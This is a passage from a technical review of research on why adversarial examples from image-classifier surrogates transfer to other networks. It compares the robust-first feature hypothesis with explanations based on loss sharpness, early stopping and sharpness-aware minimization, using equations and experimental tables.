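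Selecting less overfitted checkpoints improved transfer to transformers here, which qualifies the plateau that Gubri and colleagues saw, although this attack used a budget four times as large and combined many checkpoints. The ResNet-18 run still did worse against transformers than the mixed ensemble, and adding checkpoints from a small transformer nearly doubled its success rate. For these targets, the surrogate's architecture matters more than which of its checkpoints the attacker selects.

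Transfer doesn't seem to depend on particular training images. Li and colleagues trained a surrogate on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images and targets on the other 45,000, and the attack still succeeded 98.4% of the time. This result fits both their account and the robust-first hypothesis, since both assume that the transferable patterns belong to the data as a whole.

### Alignment in the first training steps

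Two networks can begin to share adversarial directions before either classifies images better than chance. BenShmuel (2022), in *Early Transferability of Adversarial Examples in Deep Neural Networks*, trained two fully connected networks to tell CIFAR-10 cats from dogs, using different random starting weights and different batches of images for each. After each training step, BenShmuel measured the angle between the two networks' adversarial directions, averaged over 100 test images.

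Random directions among 3,072 colour values are almost always nearly perpendicular. The smallest angle among 100,000 random pairs was 85.3°. The two untrained networks also started at nearly 90°, but after one training step on 128 images the average angle was under 40°. Both networks still had 50% accuracy, no better than guessing. One began to improve at step 3 and the other at step 10. BenShmuel also found early alignment in convolutional networks, including a VGG-11 trained on two ImageNet classes.

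BenShmuel traces the alignment to the first layer. Each neuron there has one weight for every colour value in an image, so its weights, and any update to them, form a vector the size of an image. After one step of plain SGD, the updates to different neurons were about 73° to 76° apart on average, both within a network and between networks. If the updates are large compared with the random starting weights, all the neurons' weights end up pointing in related directions. The adversarial direction is computed from those weights, so it shifts the same way in both networks.

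A network with one hidden layer shows why this can happen. Its output is $f(x) = \sum_j a_j\,\sigma(w_j \cdot x)$, where $w_j$ holds the weights of neuron $j$, $\sigma$ is the activation function and $a_j$ is the neuron's weight in the output. If the labels $y_i$ are +1 or −1 and the outputs start near zero, the first step changes $w_j$ by an amount proportional to

$$a_j \sum_i y_i\,\sigma'(w_j \cdot x_i)\,x_i$$

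This is a sum of training images, with one class added and the other subtracted. The gradient of the output with respect to an input $x$ is

$$\sum_j a_j\,\sigma'(w_j \cdot x)\,w_j$$

so each update gets multiplied by $a_j$ a second time. Since $a_j^2$ can't be negative, the updates reinforce one another, while the random starting weights largely cancel out. Adding up weakly aligned vectors can then produce strong alignment. If all the vectors have the same length and every pair is 75° apart, the sum of ten from one network is only about 39° from the sum of ten from the other.

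The two batches contain different photographs, but photographs share many properties, such as typical brightness. A batch with more cats than dogs leaves some of the average image in the sum, even if that average doesn't help tell cats from dogs. The networks can therefore align before they learn anything useful, and BenShmuel argues that alignment might occur even with images of random noise.

Alignment doesn't guarantee transfer, however, because the shared direction can be reversed if one batch has more cats and the other has more dogs. BenShmuel saw negative correlations and recorded any angle above 90° as 180° minus that angle. A recorded 40° could therefore be 140°, in which case a change that raises one network's loss would tend to lower the other's.

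Networks at chance accuracy may also have learned something. A network that labels every image "cat" scores 50% even if it is more confident about real cats than about other images, and by Ilyas and colleagues' definition that confidence would be a useful feature.

The effect is stronger with Adam than with SGD, which typically takes much smaller first steps and needs a higher learning rate to show the effect clearly. Most of the surrogates in the early-stopping experiments were trained with SGD, so initial alignment may affect their transfer curves less.

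BenShmuel suspects that early alignment has lasting effects. Pairs of networks trained to tell aeroplanes from cars reached about the same accuracy with learning rates of 0.01 and 0.0001, but the angles between their adversarial directions were very different at the end of training. Because the learning rates differed throughout, the first few steps may not have caused this difference.

### The part of the curve that needs explaining

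Transfer rises and then falls over a training run, and the robust-first hypothesis is mainly about the fall. The hypothesis doesn't cover alignment that comes only from the general resemblance between photographs, because robust and non-robust features both have to predict the label. Any explanation would predict the steep rise that follows this alignment. Under the hypothesis, the features behind the rise are mainly robust, but an attack's success rate can't show which features it used.

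A steadily falling share of robust features could explain a gradual decline like the one Benz and colleagues observed. It can't by itself explain the second peak in Gubri and colleagues' CIFAR-10 results, because the share would have to recover around epoch 100. The plateau against vision transformers is also hard to reconcile with the hypothesis. If surrogates from late in training use more of the perturbation budget on brittle features that other networks don't share, their adversarial examples should become less effective against transformers too.

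## A direct test with models trained on separated features

Gubri and colleagues tested the robust-first hypothesis more directly by tracking how transfer changed over training, using networks trained on the separated-feature datasets. They used these networks first as surrogates and then as targets.

### Surrogates trained on one kind of feature

Gubri and colleagues trained one ResNet-50 on the robust set and another on the non-robust set. Training on the non-robust set was unstable at the usual initial learning rate of 0.1, so they halved the rate for that surrogate. At every epoch, they used each surrogate to perturb ordinary CIFAR-10 test images with a plain 50-step iterative attack, then tested the perturbed images on ten ordinarily trained targets, ranging from VGG13 to DenseNet-201. They ran the experiment three times, with newly trained surrogates and a new sample of images each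 time.

Both surrogates behaved like one trained on the original images. Against all ten targets, their success rates peaked around epochs 50 and 100 and fell after each peak. In the 2023 version of the paper, which used nine targets, Gubri and colleagues described the curves as similar up to a scale factor.

This is some evidence against the robust-first hypothesis, since a surrogate with only one kind of feature has no mixture that could shift during training. But the non-robust set preserves whatever a standard network relies on, so a surrogate trained on it may learn much the same mixture as a standard network. The hypothesis would then predict the same curve.

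The altered training images could also explain the fall for the robust surrogate. When Ilyas and colleagues used an ℓ2 budget of 0.25 to attack a network trained on the robust set, it kept 77.3% accuracy on its training images, 62.5% on new images made the same way, and 48.3% on ordinary test images. As a surrogate fits its altered training images more closely, it might become worse at attacking ordinary photographs, regardless of what happens to its features.

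Finally, these surrogates show how a network learns each kind of feature alone, whereas in ordinary training the two compete. In Li and Li's patch model, for example, the network would learn the robust feature fully if the non-robust one were absent.

### Targets trained on one kind of feature

The reversed test avoids the problem of competition because its surrogate is an ordinary ResNet-50, which learns both kinds of feature together. Gubri and colleagues tested the surrogate's adversarial examples on four ResNet-50 targets, trained on the robust, non-robust, random-label and shifted-label sets. Examples from the same epoch of the surrogate's training transferred best to all four targets.

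The table compares the results with what Gubri and colleagues expected under the hypothesis. "Falls" means that the fully trained surrogate transfers less well than the early one.

| Surrogate trained on | Target trained on | Expected | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust set | Original images | Falls | Falls |
| Non-robust set | Original images | Rises | Falls |
| Original images | Robust set | Falls | Falls |
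| Original images | Non-robust, random-label or shifted-label set | Rises | Falls |

The last row is the strongest evidence against the hypothesis. A target trained on the shifted-label set relies largely on faint patterns that a small perturbation can flip. If the surrogate had come to rely more on those patterns late in training, its adversarial examples should have fooled this target more often, but they fooled it less often.

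The four targets differ greatly in how easily they are fooled, so Gubri and colleagues used a perturbation budget of 16/255 for the robust target, 2/255 for the non-robust one, and 1/255 for the other two. On CIFAR-10 images, 16/255 allows an ℓ2 distance of up to about 3.5, which is seven times the largest budget at which Ilyas and colleagues tested robustness. A budget of 1/255 allows about 0.2. Gubri and colleagues therefore tested the robust and non-robust targets on different adversarial examples, so the heights of the two targets' curves are not comparable.

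### From transfer to similar representations

Gubri and colleagues reason from these results in four steps:

1. Examples from an early checkpoint fool both robust and non-robust targets more often than examples from the final network do.
2. The better examples transfer between two networks, the more similar the networks' representations are.
3. The early representation is therefore closer to both kinds of feature than the final one.
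4. Early stopping therefore doesn't favour robust features over non-robust ones, and something unrelated to that distinction must explain why it helps.

Other researchers also treat transfer as a measure of similarity between networks. *Similarity of Neural Architectures using Adversarial Attack Transferability* (2022) uses it to sort 69 ImageNet networks into ten clusters, and a survey, *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023), lists it among the measures based on gradients and adversarial examples.

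There is a mathematical reason for this too, which Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, worked out for small perturbations. An attack with an ℓ2 budget moves the image a distance ε along the surrogate's gradient. If the target's loss is roughly linear over that distance, it rises by

$$\Delta \ell \approx \varepsilon\,\|\nabla_x \ell\|_2\,\cos\theta$$

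Here $\nabla_x \ell$ is the gradient of the target's loss, and $\theta$ is the angle between the two networks' gradients. The size of the target's gradient measures how easily small changes to the image raise the target's loss.

The budget and the target's gradient stay fixed as the surrogate trains, so in this approximation only the angle can make a given target's curve rise or fall. A target's vulnerability therefore affects the height of its curve but can't explain why the curve peaks at a particular epoch. This makes it sound to compare epochs for one target, but not to compare different targets.

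However, the angle describes how two networks' losses respond to small changes in an image, not how the networks represent it. *Graph-Based Similarity of Neural Network Representations* (2021) reports a case where attacks transferred even though the networks' representations differed. It tested adversarial examples made against a VGG-16 on VGG networks with different initializations. The networks' representations were fairly similar at every depth on ordinary images, but not on adversarial images that fooled them. This is a limited test because the attacks succeeded only 41% to 56% of the time even against the original VGG-16.

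*The Relationship Between Network Similarity and Transferability of Adversarial Attacks* (Klause and Bunzel, 2025) compared 20 convolutional networks using centered kernel alignment, which measures whether images with similar representations in one network also have similar representations in another. None of the 14 attacks tested had transfer rates that correlated consistently with similarity across all the networks. A decision tree given the similarity scores and the number of layers predicted success rates for some attacks with over 90% accuracy, but those attacks had average success rates of 92% to 94%, so there was little variation to predict. Comparing different architectures is also a harsher test than comparing checkpoints of a single ResNet-50, where similarity might track transfer better.

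Unlike similarity, transfer can also depend on direction. *Understanding and Enhancing the Transferability of Adversarial Examples* (2018) found that examples can transfer well from one network to another but poorly in reverse. Klause and Bunzel's largest RegNet was the easiest target for all 14 attacks and the worst surrogate for eight of them. A good surrogate must therefore have some advantage besides resembling its targets.

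### The effect of a smoother surrogate

One such advantage is smoothness, meaning that the loss gradient changes little as the image changes. Miller and Vosoughi blame the opposite, high curvature, for the late decline in transfer. *Understanding and Enhancing the Transferability of Adversarial Examples* found that local roughness harms transfer, and Demontis and colleagues list the variability of the surrogate's loss and the angle between gradients as separate influences.

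In *Why Does Little Robustness Help?*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2023) adversarially trained surrogates with various perturbation budgets. As the training budget grew, the surrogates' gradients became less similar to the targets', but transfer at first improved. With an attack budget of 8/255 on CIFAR-10, the success rate against VGG-16 was 71.4% for standard surrogates and 82.7% for adversarially trained ones. Zhang and colleagues suggest that smoothness improved quickly enough to outweigh the loss of similarity. With larger training budgets, smoothness had little room left to improve, similarity kept falling, and transfer declined.

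They also measured how strongly each property correlated with transfer across surrogates trained in many different ways. These are the averages over four CIFAR-10 targets:

| Attack budget | Correlation with gradient similarity | Correlation with smoothness |
|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | 0.89 | 0.51 |
| 8/255 | 0.79 | 0.64 |
| 16/255 | 0.70 | 0.74 |

Smoothness matters more at larger budgets because the attack moves the image further from the original, where the initial gradient is less reliable. On ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, gradient similarity remained the better predictor at all three budgets.

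This affects how we should read Gubri and colleagues' reversed test. At 16/255, the curve for the robust target may reflect the surrogate's smoothness as much as its similarity to the target. If the trend in the table continues to smaller budgets, similarity should matter much more at 1/255 and 2/255. Transfer is therefore a better guide to similarity at these two budgets, where the curves contradict the hypothesis, though only to similarity of gradients and not of representations.

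Miller and Vosoughi's results also suggest caution about larger budgets. At their budget of about 13/255, transfer often fell late in training while gradient similarity hardly declined.

### How a feature effect could stay hidden

Even if transfer measured similarity perfectly, the mixture of features could change while both curves fall. Suppose a surrogate's gradient has three components: one along a robust pattern, one along a non-robust pattern, and one along a pattern that no target uses. One target uses only the robust pattern, and another uses only the non-robust one. This table gives the cosine similarity between the surrogate's gradient and each target's, using invented numbers.

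| Surrogate's gradient | Robust target | Non-robust target |
|---|---|---|
| Early: (4, 3, 0) | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Late, only the non-robust part has grown: (4, 6, 0) | 0.55 | 0.83 |
| Late, the unshared part has grown too: (4, 6, 10) | 0.32 | 0.49 |

The non-robust component doubles in both late cases, as the falling-share version of the hypothesis predicts. If nothing else changes, similarity to the robust target falls and similarity to the non-robust target rises, which produces the expected X. If the unshared component also grows, both similarities fall and the X disappears, even though the shift between robust and non-robust features is the same.

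The shift would still show in the sizes of the two declines, because similarity falls by 59% for the robust target and only 19% for the non-robust one. In the real experiment, this kind of comparison is unreliable because the budgets differ. Success rates also respond unevenly to changes in similarity. They hardly change when nearly all attacks succeed or nearly all fail.

The learning rate could affect all the curves in this way, since Gubri and colleagues cut it at the same epochs for every surrogate. If a lower rate first improves a surrogate's attacks on every target and later makes its gradients more specific to itself, these changes could hide a smaller effect of the feature mixture.

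The surrogates trained on separated features limit how much of the fall in transfer a changing mixture of robust and non-robust features could explain. If the changing mixture caused much of the fall, the ordinary surrogate should lose a larger fraction of its peak success rate than the other two. Curves that differ only by a scale factor would mean that all three lose the same fraction, which would suggest that the mixture has little effect. But Gubri and colleagues judged the match by the shape of the curves, and impurities in the datasets could make the surrogates more alike than they would be if the features were fully separated.

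### What the test refutes and leaves open

The results are good evidence that the order of feature learning isn't enough to explain the benefit of early stopping. This conclusion doesn't depend on treating transfer as similarity. Under the hypothesis, an early surrogate is better because its examples exploit robust features. But it is also better against targets that have few robust features to exploit, where the final network's supposed shift towards non-robust features gives it no net advantage. Some other factor must improve the early surrogate or harm the late one.

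A defender of the hypothesis could reply that learning brittle features makes the surrogate's loss rougher, which weakens its attacks on every target. This would explain every row of the comparison table, but the cause would be the smoothness of the loss rather than robust features transferring better. The defender would also need evidence that brittle features cause the roughness. The results don't rule out a graded version of the hypothesis either, in which only the most brittle features harm transfer.

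Whether networks learn robust features first remains open. Gubri and colleagues wrote in 2023 that the X should appear only after initial convergence, the early period in which the surrogate is still rapidly learning the task. The shift to non-robust features could be over by then if it comes as early in ordinary training as it did in Benz and colleagues' conflict dataset. In that case, the curves would show no X even if networks do learn robust features first.

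Gubri and colleagues say in their abstract that they "tend to refute" the hypothesis, but they reject it outright in their conclusion. They seem justified in rejecting the idea that early stopping works by trading non-robust features for robust ones. But these curves are not enough even to "tend to refute" the claim about learning order.

### A more decisive design

A better test would save checkpoints of an ordinary surrogate several times per epoch at the start of training, when the order of learning should be visible. If the surrogate learns robust features first, its adversarial examples should transfer well to robust targets before they transfer well to non-robust ones. Training a second surrogate at a constant learning rate would help separate changes in the surrogate's features from the effects of the learning-rate cuts.

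The targets should cover several degrees of brittleness. Researchers could build their training images from reference networks adversarially trained with different budgets. Starting the images from random noise instead of photographs might also produce cleaner robust sets. When Ilyas and colleagues tried this, the network kept 29.4% accuracy under an ℓ2 attack of size 0.5, compared with 21.9% when the images started from photographs. Its accuracy on unaltered images was almost the same, at 84.1% compared with 85.4%.

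The next step is to try each checkpoint's adversarial examples on every target at every budget. Recording the rise in each target's loss as well as its error rate would show changes even where almost all attacks succeed or almost all fail. If transfer to robust targets falls further from its own peak than transfer to brittle targets does at the same budget, that would suggest a change in the mixture of features.

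*Understanding and Enhancing the Transferability of Adversarial Examples* proposes an attack that averages the surrogate's gradient over the neighbourhood of each image, which suppresses local roughness. Researchers could repeat the test with this attack to separate the feature explanation from smoothness. If early stopping then lost its advantage against every target, roughness would probably explain the advantage. If the advantage survived only against robust targets, that would support the feature explanation.

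Researchers could also measure shared representations directly, using a method from *A Little Robustness Goes a Long Way* (2021). The method alters one image until the surrogate represents it much like a second image, then measures the cosine similarity of the two images' representations in the target network. The paper averages this over 9,900 pairs for each surrogate. Because the measurement doesn't depend on whether the target changes its prediction, it could show whether an early checkpoint shares more of its representations with robust targets, non-robust targets, or both.

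## Changing the learning rate and the sharpness of the surrogate

Gubri and colleagues propose that the shape of the loss surface, rather than a shift from robust to non-robust features, explains why early surrogates transfer better. The loss surface is the training loss as a function of the network's weights. They argue that a surrogate transfers best when its weights lie in a wide, flat region of this surface, and that transfer falls as training moves the weights into a narrow, sharp one. They tested this by changing when the learning rate was cut and by training surrogates in a way that favours flat regions.

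### Moving the cut

On the standard CIFAR-10 schedule, the best checkpoints came just after epoch 50, when the learning rate is first cut. Gubri and colleagues trained five ResNet-50 surrogates, each with a single cut at epoch 25, 50, 75, 100 or 125, and a sixth with no cut.

In all five, transfer peaked just after the cut. The peak was smaller when the cut came at epoch 25, before the network's rapid early learning had ended. Without a cut, transfer reached a plateau and never peaked.

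A surrogate can therefore train for 125 epochs at the original learning rate without reaching its best checkpoint, so the length of training doesn't determine when that checkpoint comes. The robust-first hypothesis could still explain why transfer falls some time after a cut, if the network needs the lower rate to learn its non-robust features. But it doesn't explain why transfer jumps first.

Gubri and colleagues explain both the jump and the fall by comparing the loss surface to a valley. Suppose the loss along one direction is $\tfrac{1}{2}\lambda w^2$, where $w$ is the distance from the valley floor and $\lambda$ is the curvature. A training step with learning rate $\eta$ then changes $w$ to

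$$w \leftarrow (1 - \eta\lambda)\,w$$

With $\lambda = 15$ and $\eta = 0.1$, the factor is −0.5, so each step overshoots the valley floor. In real training, the randomness of the batches keeps the weights bouncing from side to side. After a cut to $\eta = 0.01$, the factor is 0.85, and the weights approach the floor from one side. In a narrower valley with $\lambda = 25$, the factor is −1.5 at the higher rate, which drives the weights out, and 0.75 at the lower rate, which lets them settle. A cut would therefore first take the network to a better point in a wide valley, then let it settle into narrower valleys.

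To check the first part of this account, they estimated at every fourth training step whether the step had overshot the lowest point in its direction. Steps overshot more in the five epochs before the first cut than in the five after it. The same difference appeared around the second cut, but the statistical evidence was weaker.

### Measuring sharpness

The Hessian, $H$, is the table of second derivatives of the loss with respect to every pair of weights. Near a minimum, a small move $\delta$ in the weights raises the loss by about $\tfrac{1}{2}\delta^\top H \delta$. The largest eigenvalue of $H$, $\lambda_{\max}$, is the curvature in the steepest direction, and the trace, $\mathrm{tr}(H)$, is the sum of the curvatures in all directions. For a move of length $r$ in a network with $N$ weights,

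$$\text{largest rise} \approx \tfrac{1}{2} r^2 \lambda_{\max}, \qquad \text{average rise} \approx \frac{r^2\,\mathrm{tr}(H)}{2N}$$

With three weights and eigenvalues of 10, 1 and 1, a move of length 0.1 raises the loss by 0.05 in the worst direction and by 0.02 on average.

Gubri and colleagues estimated both quantities at every epoch, using 1,000 CIFAR-10 training images. Both fell abruptly at each cut in the learning rate, just as transfer peaked. Afterwards the loss kept falling, but sharpness slowly rose and transfer declined.

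This match in timing doesn't show that sharpness controls transfer, because cutting the learning rate also usually makes the network more accurate and more confident, and confidence alone can lower the Hessian. In a two-class network, the curvature of the loss with respect to the output is $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability the network gives to the correct class. As $p$ rises from 0.9 to 0.99, the curvature falls from 0.09 to about 0.01. Part of the drop in sharpness at each cut could therefore come from higher confidence rather than a move to a wider minimum.

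Sharpness also depends on the scale of the weights, which can change without changing the network's output. For example, suppose a network with two weights, $a$ and $b$, outputs $abx$ and is correct when $ab = 1$. With the loss $\tfrac{1}{2}(ab-1)^2$, the trace of the Hessian at any solution is $a^2 + b^2$. That is 2 if both weights equal 1, but about 100 if $a = 10$ and $b = 0.1$. Both networks compute the same function, so they have the same adversarial examples. Sharpness therefore can't determine transfer by itself, although it may be a useful guide when the networks come from similar training runs.

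### Sharpness-aware minimization

A better test changes sharpness while leaving the learning-rate schedule alone. Sharpness-aware minimization (SAM) does this by replacing each ordinary training step with four smaller ones:

1. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current weights, $w$.
2. Move the weights uphill along that gradient by a fixed distance $\rho$, to $w + \epsilon$, where $\epsilon = \rho\,\nabla L(w)/\|\nabla L(w)\|$.
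3. Compute the gradient again at this worse point.
4. Return to $w$ and take the training step with the second gradient: $w \leftarrow w - \eta\,\nabla L(w+\epsilon)$.

In the valley example, the second gradient is at least $\lambda\rho$ even right beside the floor. With $\rho = 0.05$, that is 1.25 in a valley with curvature 25 and 0.05 in one with curvature 1. SAM therefore keeps moving weights near the floor of a sharp valley but barely moves them in a flat one. It needs two gradients per step, which doubles the computation needed for training.

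The original SAM paper used $\rho = 0.05$ to improve accuracy on ordinary images. Gubri and colleagues tuned $\rho$ for transfer on CIFAR-10, using separate images and target models, and found that a much larger value worked best (their paper gives 0.3 in the main text and 0.4 in the appendix). The table shows average success rates over ten targets with a ResNet-50 surrogate and a budget of 4/255. Weight averaging uses the mean of the weights from the last quarter of training.

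| Surrogate training | ImageNet | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Full training | 17.8% | 56.1% |
| Early stopping | 20.0% | 70.2% |
| Weight averaging | 20.8% | 60.3% |
| SAM, large neighbourhood, uphill gradient only every fifth step | 34.9% | 77.5% |
| SAM, large neighbourhood | 48.8% | 85.5% |
| SAM variant that adjusts for the scale of the weights, large neighbourhood | 53.1% | 85.7% |

SAM improved on early stopping by 28.8 points on ImageNet and 15.3 on CIFAR-10. The SAM surrogates followed the same learning-rate schedule as the others, so the schedule can't explain the difference. With the large neighbourhood, transfer was also highest at the end of training, which is hard to explain under the robust-first hypothesis. If long training harms transfer by adding non-robust features, there must be a reason why SAM prevents this.

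Better classification doesn't explain the improvement. On ImageNet, SAM with the large neighbourhood lowered a ResNet-50's accuracy on unaltered images from 75.7% to 74.5%. A ResNet-18's accuracy was 69.8% with ordinary training, 70.3% with the original neighbourhood and 67.9% with the large one. On CIFAR-10, accuracy hardly changed. Strongly restraining the weights doesn't necessarily have the same effect either. When Gubri and colleagues varied weight decay, the best value for ResNet-50 and ResNet-101 surrogates was the one they had used to train the targets, and ResNet-18 surrogates did better with less.

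SAM's benefit depended heavily on the target. On ImageNet, SAM raised the success rate from 44.5% to 85.7% against another ResNet-50, but only from 1.8% to 4.0% against a vision transformer.

The same experiments suggest that the late decline in transfer is reversible. LGV trains a finished network further at a high learning rate and saves weights along the way. Averaging those weights into a single ResNet-50 gave a mean transfer success rate of about 39% on ImageNet, more than twice that of the finished network. If non-robust features caused the decline, a few more epochs of ordinary training on the same images must have removed them or greatly reduced their influence. It seems more likely that the high learning rate moved the weights out of a sharp minimum.

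### What SAM changes besides sharpness

Zhang, Hu and colleagues tested SAM surrogates independently. In targeted attacks on a CIFAR-10 DenseNet-121, with a budget of 8/255, SAM raised the success rate from 70.8% to 93.4%. They also tried favouring flat regions by penalising the squared length of the loss gradient with respect to the weights, but this helped much less. The table shows untargeted success rates against a VGG-16 on ImageNette at the same budget.

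| Surrogate training | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Standard | 28.7% |
| Penalty on the weight gradient | 33.3% |
| SAM | 58.7% |
| Penalty on the loss gradient with respect to the image | 62.5% |
| Penalty on the output gradient with respect to the image | 68.5% |

The two penalties on image gradients smooth the network's response to changes in its input but don't directly restrain sharpness in the weights. Surrogates trained with these penalties transferred better than SAM surrogates in most ImageNette comparisons, but worse in most CIFAR-10 ones. A surrogate can therefore transfer well without being explicitly trained towards flat weights, and such training doesn't always help much.

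SAM seems to work partly by making the surrogate's gradients more like those of other networks. The average cosine similarity between the gradients of a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 surrogate and a VGG-16 target was 0.141 with standard training, 0.153 with the weight-gradient penalty and 0.196 with SAM. Zhang, Hu and colleagues speculate that a SAM network acts like the average of many networks, so attacking it is like attacking an ensemble. That would fit the high success rates that Li, He and colleagues got by attacking many checkpoints together.

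The LGV results support the idea that SAM finds a better region of the loss surface. On CIFAR-10, adversarial examples from a single SAM surrogate fooled a ResNet-50 76.8% of the time with a perturbation size of 4/255. Continuing the surrogate's training with ordinary SGD at a high learning rate and attacking the resulting collection of networks lowered the rate to 70.8%, while continuing with SAM instead raised it to 81.5%. More networks should normally help an attack, so leaving the region must have hurt transfer more than the extra networks helped.

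They also compared vision transformers as ImageNet surrogates. A SAM-trained ViT-B/16 gave success rates 11 to 32 percentage points higher than the usual one against all six targets. But the usual network was also trained on a larger dataset and on heavily altered images, so SAM may not account for the whole difference.

Researchers first took an interest in flat regions as an explanation for good performance on new data, and that explanation is also disputed. *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) examined language models after further training on particular tasks. Knowing the Hessian trace as well as the loss did not help predict which learning rate and batch size would give the best results on the training task. The trace was more informative about general ability. Across eight models trained with two optimizers, a lower trace went with better instruction-following (rank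 correlation −0.71, compared with −0.36 for the loss). In a separate comparison, sharper models tended to do better on the task they were trained on and worse on general ability. This pattern resembles that of a surrogate late in training, whose accuracy rises while its transfer falls. However, the correlations come from only eight models, and keeping a general ability is different from producing attacks that fool other networks.

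### Flatness around the adversarial example

Most recent work on flatness and transfer concerns flatness with respect to the input image rather than the weights. It keeps the weights fixed and examines how much the surrogate's loss changes when the adversarial image changes slightly. *Beyond Deceptive Flatness* (2025) explains the analogy behind this work, in which optimising a perturbation is like training a model, and trying the perturbation on unseen target models is like testing.

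*Boosting Adversarial Transferability by Achieving Flat Local Maxima* (2023) reported that adversarial examples in flatter regions transfer better, but acknowledged that little theory explained why. *Boosting Adversarial Transferability with Low-Cost Optimization via Maximin Expected Flatness* (2024) compared nine attacks and found that those with rougher regions around their examples transferred worse, with rank correlations from −0.87 to −1. *Seeking Flat Minima over Diverse Surrogates for Improved Adversarial Transferability* (2025) then gave a theoretical result that finding a flat region improves transfer as long as the difference between surrogate and target is limited. That condition may be one reason SAM helps so little when a convolutional surrogate is used to attack a vision transformer.

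These results don't confirm Gubri and colleagues' account of early stopping, because a loss that is flat around an image isn't necessarily flat around the model's weights. Zhang, Hu and colleagues found that SAM also smooths the loss around images, but less than the image-gradient penalties do. Liu, Guo and Gao (2026), in *Learning with Bilevel-Minimax Optimization for Efficient and Reliable Transfer Attacks*, mention in passing that undertrained surrogates flatten loss landscapes, but don't specify whether they mean the loss around images or around weights.

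The RAP attack lets us compare the two kinds of flatness. At each step, RAP finds the nearby image on which the attack works worst and improves the attack there, much as SAM does with weights. In the benchmark by Wang and colleagues, RAP's average success rate was 53.6%, compared with 38.3% for the momentum attack. On ImageNet at 4/255, Gubri and colleagues found that switching from the plain attack to RAP raised the success rate with a standard surrogate by 8.4 points, from 17.8% to 26.2%. Switching to a SAM surrogate instead raised it by 30.9 points, and doing both raised it by 38.4, almost the sum of the two gains. If SAM worked only by making the surroundings of each image flatter, we would expect the gains to overlap more.

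### Does SAM favour robust features?

The flatness account would be less of a rival to the feature account if SAM also changed which features a network uses. Zhang, He and colleagues (2024), in *On the Duality Between Sharpness-Aware Minimization and Adversarial Training*, argue that it does. They study a linear classifier with one robust feature, which is right most of the time, and many faint non-robust ones, each with an average strength of $m$. Let $W$ be the weight on the robust feature divided by the total weight on the others. Adversarial training with an image budget of $\varepsilon$, and SAM with a small neighbourhood of size $\rho$, change this ratio to

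$$W_{\text{adv}} = W\,\frac{m}{m-\varepsilon}, \qquad W_{\text{SAM}} \approx W\left(1 + \tfrac{2}{3}\rho^2\right)$$

With $m = 0.2$, adversarial training with a budget of 0.1 doubles the ratio, while SAM with $\rho = 0.1$ raises it by less than 1%. These two sizes aren't directly comparable, because the budget limits changes to images and $\rho$ limits changes to weights. Still, SAM's effect in this model is tiny unless $\rho$ is large, and the approximation no longer applies when it is.

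The effect was much larger in deep networks. Under an ℓ2 attack of size 32/255, accuracy rose from 3.4% with the Adam optimizer to 25.4% with SAM. SAM also improved accuracy on unaltered images. Zhang, He and colleagues take this as evidence that SAM networks learn more robust features.

Crawford and colleagues disagree. They trained a CIFAR-10 ResNet-50 using SAM with $\rho = 0.3$ and repeated their test for adversarial examples that fool one network but hardly affect other copies of it. The last two columns show the share of successful examples that were of this kind.

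| Attack budget | Accuracy under attack, standard | Accuracy under attack, SAM | Network-specific, standard | Network-specific, SAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 66.5% | 79.1% | 64.3% | 27.8% |
| 3/255 | 3.7% | 7.5% | 39.6% | 16.2% |
| 5/255 | 0.7% | 0.7% | 14.5% | 3.8% |

They then measured the smallest change that flips the features a network shares with its copies. They computed gradients on the copies and tested the changes on the network itself. The average was 0.013 per colour value, or about 3/255, for both the standard network and the SAM network, and 0.051 for an adversarially trained network. SAM had removed many weaknesses specific to one network, but the shared features were as easy to flip as in the standard network.

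This could also explain Zhang, He and colleagues' result. Their attack had an ℓ2 size of about 0.125, but Crawford and colleagues found that flipping shared features took an average ℓ2 change of 0.38. If the networks are comparable, most attacks at the smaller size would have to exploit weaknesses specific to one network, the kind SAM removes.

A surrogate with fewer such weaknesses should be better, because less of the perturbation goes into directions that no target shares. It would also be better against both robust and non-robust targets, which fits the missing X in the direct test. But this can't be the whole explanation. At 8/255, only 0.2% of the examples against the standard network were specific to it, yet in Gubri and colleagues' experiments, SAM with a large neighbourhood raised the success rate against VGG19 at that budget from 60.5% to 95.6%. SAM must also reduce weaknesses that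 copies of one architecture share with each other but not with other architectures.

### Sharpness and the order of learning

SAM may also change how quickly a network learns different features. *Changing the Training Data Distribution to Reduce Simplicity Bias Improves In-distribution Generalization* (Nguyen, Haddad and colleagues, 2024) studies a two-layer network with a cubic activation, like the one in Li and Li's patch model. Every image contains a weaker feature, which the network learns slowly, and most also contain a stronger one in another patch, which it learns fast. Early in training, both gradient descent and SAM learn only the fast feature, but the gap between the two features grows more slowly with SAM.

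Nguyen and colleagues also prove that the slow feature makes up a larger part of each SAM update after adjusting for the update's overall size. So although SAM takes more steps to learn the fast feature, the smaller gap doesn't just reflect slower learning overall.

Li and Li's patch model shows how this can happen. SAM's uphill move undoes more of whatever the network is learning fastest. In the model, the robust weight grows in proportion to 8 times its square, and the non-robust weight in proportion to 15 times its square. Suppose both weights equal 1 in some unit, and the uphill move reduces each by 0.02 times its growth rate. The robust weight falls to 0.84 and the non-robust weight to 0.70. Their growth rates are then $8 \times 0.84^2 = 5.6$ and $15 \times 0.70^2 = 7.4$, so the non-robust feature's advantage shrinks from a factor of 1.9 to 1.3.

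The effect on transfer then depends on which features the network learns faster. In Li and Li's model these are the non-robust features, so SAM would shift the network towards robust features, which could partly explain its success as a surrogate. If networks learn robust features first, as Benz and colleagues found on their conflict images, SAM would make the network learn non-robust features relatively sooner. Under the robust-first hypothesis, that should make SAM surrogates worse, but they are much better.

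The theorem covers only early training in a small network, while SAM's transfer advantage lasts until the end of training. Training a network with SAM on Benz and colleagues' conflict images would be a more direct check. If it switched from predicting the robust class to predicting the non-robust one earlier than an SGD-trained network, and its adversarial examples still transferred better, the advantage could hardly come from relying more on robust features.

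## Whether more robust surrogates transfer better

Researchers have tested whether robust features transfer better, regardless of when they are learned, by making fully trained surrogates more robust, mainly through adversarial training or by leaving out batch normalization. A small increase in the surrogate's robustness often greatly improves transfer to ordinary targets, but a larger increase can undo the gain.

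### Training against very small perturbations

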